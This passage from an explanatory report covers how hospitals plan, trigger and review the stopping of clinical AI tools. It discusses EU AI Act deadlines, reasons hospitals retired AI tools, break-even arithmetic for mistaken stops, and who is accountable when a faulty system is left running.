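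Under the original Act, these duties would start in August 2026 for systems listed by their use, such as emergency triage, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, so organisations using older guides should check the dates against the amended text.

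The Act affects airliners and air traffic control mainly through aviation law. When the Commission makes aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. Those requirements do not include the deployer's duty to suspend use, so an airline's duty to stop using a faulty adviser would have to come from aviation rules, such as those EASA is preparing.

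A stop button is of limited use to overseers who don't understand how the system works. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, argue that companies building on another firm's general-purpose model may not get the technical information they need to show compliance. The deployer may then struggle to oversee the product. Their example is recruitment software, but a hospital chatbot built on another firm's model would have the same problem.

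### Planning the shut-off before launch

Some American hospitals now design the control for shutting off an AI tool before they start using it. A hospital has more bargaining power over a vendor before it signs the contract, and other software does not yet depend on the tool. Health technology leaders at Parkview Health in Indiana and elsewhere gave these reasons in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026).

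According to Joyce and colleagues, the team that wants the tool needs to propose a plan with safety measurements and thresholds, a procedure for pausing or disabling the tool, and a substitute way of working. It also names the people who will review the results and make the final safety decisions. The governance team can accept or change the plan.

At Duke's hospitals, staff who report a safety incident can flag that AI was involved. A clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team then join the investigation, and severe cases go to senior AI leaders. This is easier for staff than a separate reporting system, but it depends on them knowing that AI was involved. Joyce and colleagues warn that patients often don't know and that staff awareness varies. The software could set the flag automatically whenever an AI had scored the patient in the previous day.

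The white paper draws on a workshop and conversations with experts, and one of its authors works in Duke's AI governance programme. It usefully describes good practice but does not measure whether that practice prevents harm.

Many hospitals may not be fully prepared to limit or stop an AI adviser. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* retrospectively applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in Britain's National Health Service. Preparation was more complete for procurement and information governance than for staff readiness, local testing, monitoring and rules for when to stop the AI. The sample is small, and the researchers did not formally check whether different assessors would give the same scores.

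Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight disappears when the software goes live. That goes too far, because oversight may exist without being reported, and Yesil does not name the review or its authors. The result still gives hospitals good reason to ask who will oversee their AI after launch.

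### Why hospitals dropped AI tools

*The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* (Becker's Hospital Review) collects explanations from hospital executives. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) adds a case from Nebraska.

| Organisation | Tool | Reason for dropping it |
|---|---|---|
| FMOL Health | Billing | Much harder to install than the hospital had been told |
| Baptist Health South Florida | Guide to the right kind of care | Fewer than 100 users a month, and poor advice |
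| City of Hope | Clinical documentation | Data security and privacy |
| Mahaska Health | Stand-alone pilots | Unproven in clinical work, or likely to duplicate Epic's tools |
| Nebraska Medicine | Cancer registry | Accuracy stopped improving at about 80% |

None of these executives cited patient harm as the reason. FMOL cancelled its contract before launch, so that tool never advised anyone. The problem with Baptist's tool was the closest to a safety concern, because nine times out of ten it directed patients to urgent or emergency care when another option would have suited them better. Such advice wastes money and fills emergency departments, but it is less dangerous than sending a seriously ill person home.

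Withdrawals for safety do happen, as when the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts after nurses complained. They may be more common than the list suggests, because executives may prefer to tell a reporter about withdrawing a billing tool.

Hospitals should record cost and safety reasons for withdrawing an AI tool separately, because different people need to make these decisions, and at different speeds. A decision about cost can wait for the next budget meeting, but a safety decision can't, and the finance department should not be able to delay it. Staff need a fallback just as much when a tool is dropped to save money, because it may have been working well.

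The two kinds of reason can be hard to separate. Nurses may stop using a tool because they have noticed mistakes in its advice, and the hospital may record this as "low use". Before retiring an unpopular tool, the owner should ask several users why they stopped using it. If they stopped because the advice was bad, other hospitals with the same tool need to know.

### Stopping a useful system too readily

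One objection to letting front-line workers stop the AI is that they will do it too often. A tired nurse may switch off a useful score to get some quiet, and patients will lose its protection.

How much this matters depends mostly on the speed of the review. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a working score prevents 2 units of harm a day and a faulty one causes 8. Suppose also that a nurse stops a faulty score two days earlier than the hospital otherwise would, preventing 16 units of harm.

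| Length of a mistaken stop | Harm from a mistaken stop | Share of stops that must be right to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Four hours | 0.33 | 2% |
| One day | 2 | 11% |
| One week | 14 | 47% |

If each stop is reviewed within four hours, the hospital gains even if 19 stops in 20 are mistaken. If the score stays off until a weekly committee meeting, nearly half of the stops must be right for the hospital to gain. A hospital worried about needless stops should therefore first speed up its reviews. The calculation leaves out the disruption caused by switching the score off and on, which would matter if nurses stopped it every night.

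Staff are probably at least as likely to stop a faulty system too late as to stop a sound one unnecessarily, since people often fail to notice misleading advice, as in the Ohio State experiment. If staff repeatedly switch off a score, the owner should find out why before taking away their power to do so. Twenty stops in a month on one ward may mean the alerts there are too frequent, even if the predictions are sound.

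### Keeping a costly system too long

The opposite objection, that a committee will never stop a system it chose and paid for, is too strong, because committees have retired some. But most of those were pilots, little used or not yet launched, so they were easy to stop. It would be harder to stop an expensive system that hundreds of nurses use every day.

John Muir Health in California kept some AI pilots that had fallen short on outcomes or adoption because the vendors were improving them in response to feedback, its chief medical information officer told Becker's Hospital Review. This may turn out to be right, but a vendor can always promise another improvement, so the hospital should set a date for judging each pilot and the result that would end it.

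Money already spent is a poor reason to keep using an AI adviser. Suppose a hospital has paid $2 million for a system that costs another $300,000 a year. The $2 million is gone either way. The committee should ask only whether the system will do enough good to justify the $300,000 and the risk of bad advice.

Committees could make it easier to withdraw an AI adviser by giving each approval an end date. If approval lapses after a year unless the committee renews it, the system's supporters have to show that it still works. Staff would have to prepare the fallback before that date, or the committee might renew only because it has no alternative. Some of the people who vote on renewal should have had no part in buying the system.

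For urgent faults, the best protection against a reluctant committee is to have the owner stop the system as soon as a measurement crosses a set limit, and to convene the committee afterwards. The committee's reluctance then matters only when it sets the limits or reviews the result. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, it is still unsettled which measurements should trigger action in clinical AI, so committees should expect to revise their first limits.

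### Answering for the decision

Stopping the AI is riskier for a nurse than leaving it running, even when stopping it is safer for patients. A nurse who stops it is named in the record if a patient then deteriorates unnoticed, but if the nurse leaves a faulty AI running and a patient dies, the record may contain only the AI's low score.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for unclear or neglected responsibilities in choosing, monitoring and correcting clinical AI. Law exists, but hospitals and developers do not always know or fulfil their responsibilities. In an issue brief, the American Medical Association has tried to assign distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and healthcare organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

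A stop button can make the problem worse if the overseer lacks the time or evidence to decide whether to use it. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers may become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused. After an accident, for example, a hospital could blame a nurse who had the power to stop the AI but did not use it. Investigators should first ask whether the nurse had a realistic chance to notice the fault and act. If not, the people who designed the arrangement are responsible.

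Decisions should also be judged by what people knew at the time. A low threshold for withdrawal makes some mistaken stops inevitable, and a nurse who makes one has followed the policy.

A hospital that reviews only the cases where staff stopped the AI teaches them that stopping it leads to questions. Hospitals should review just as closely the cases where a trigger for stopping the AI was met but it stayed on.
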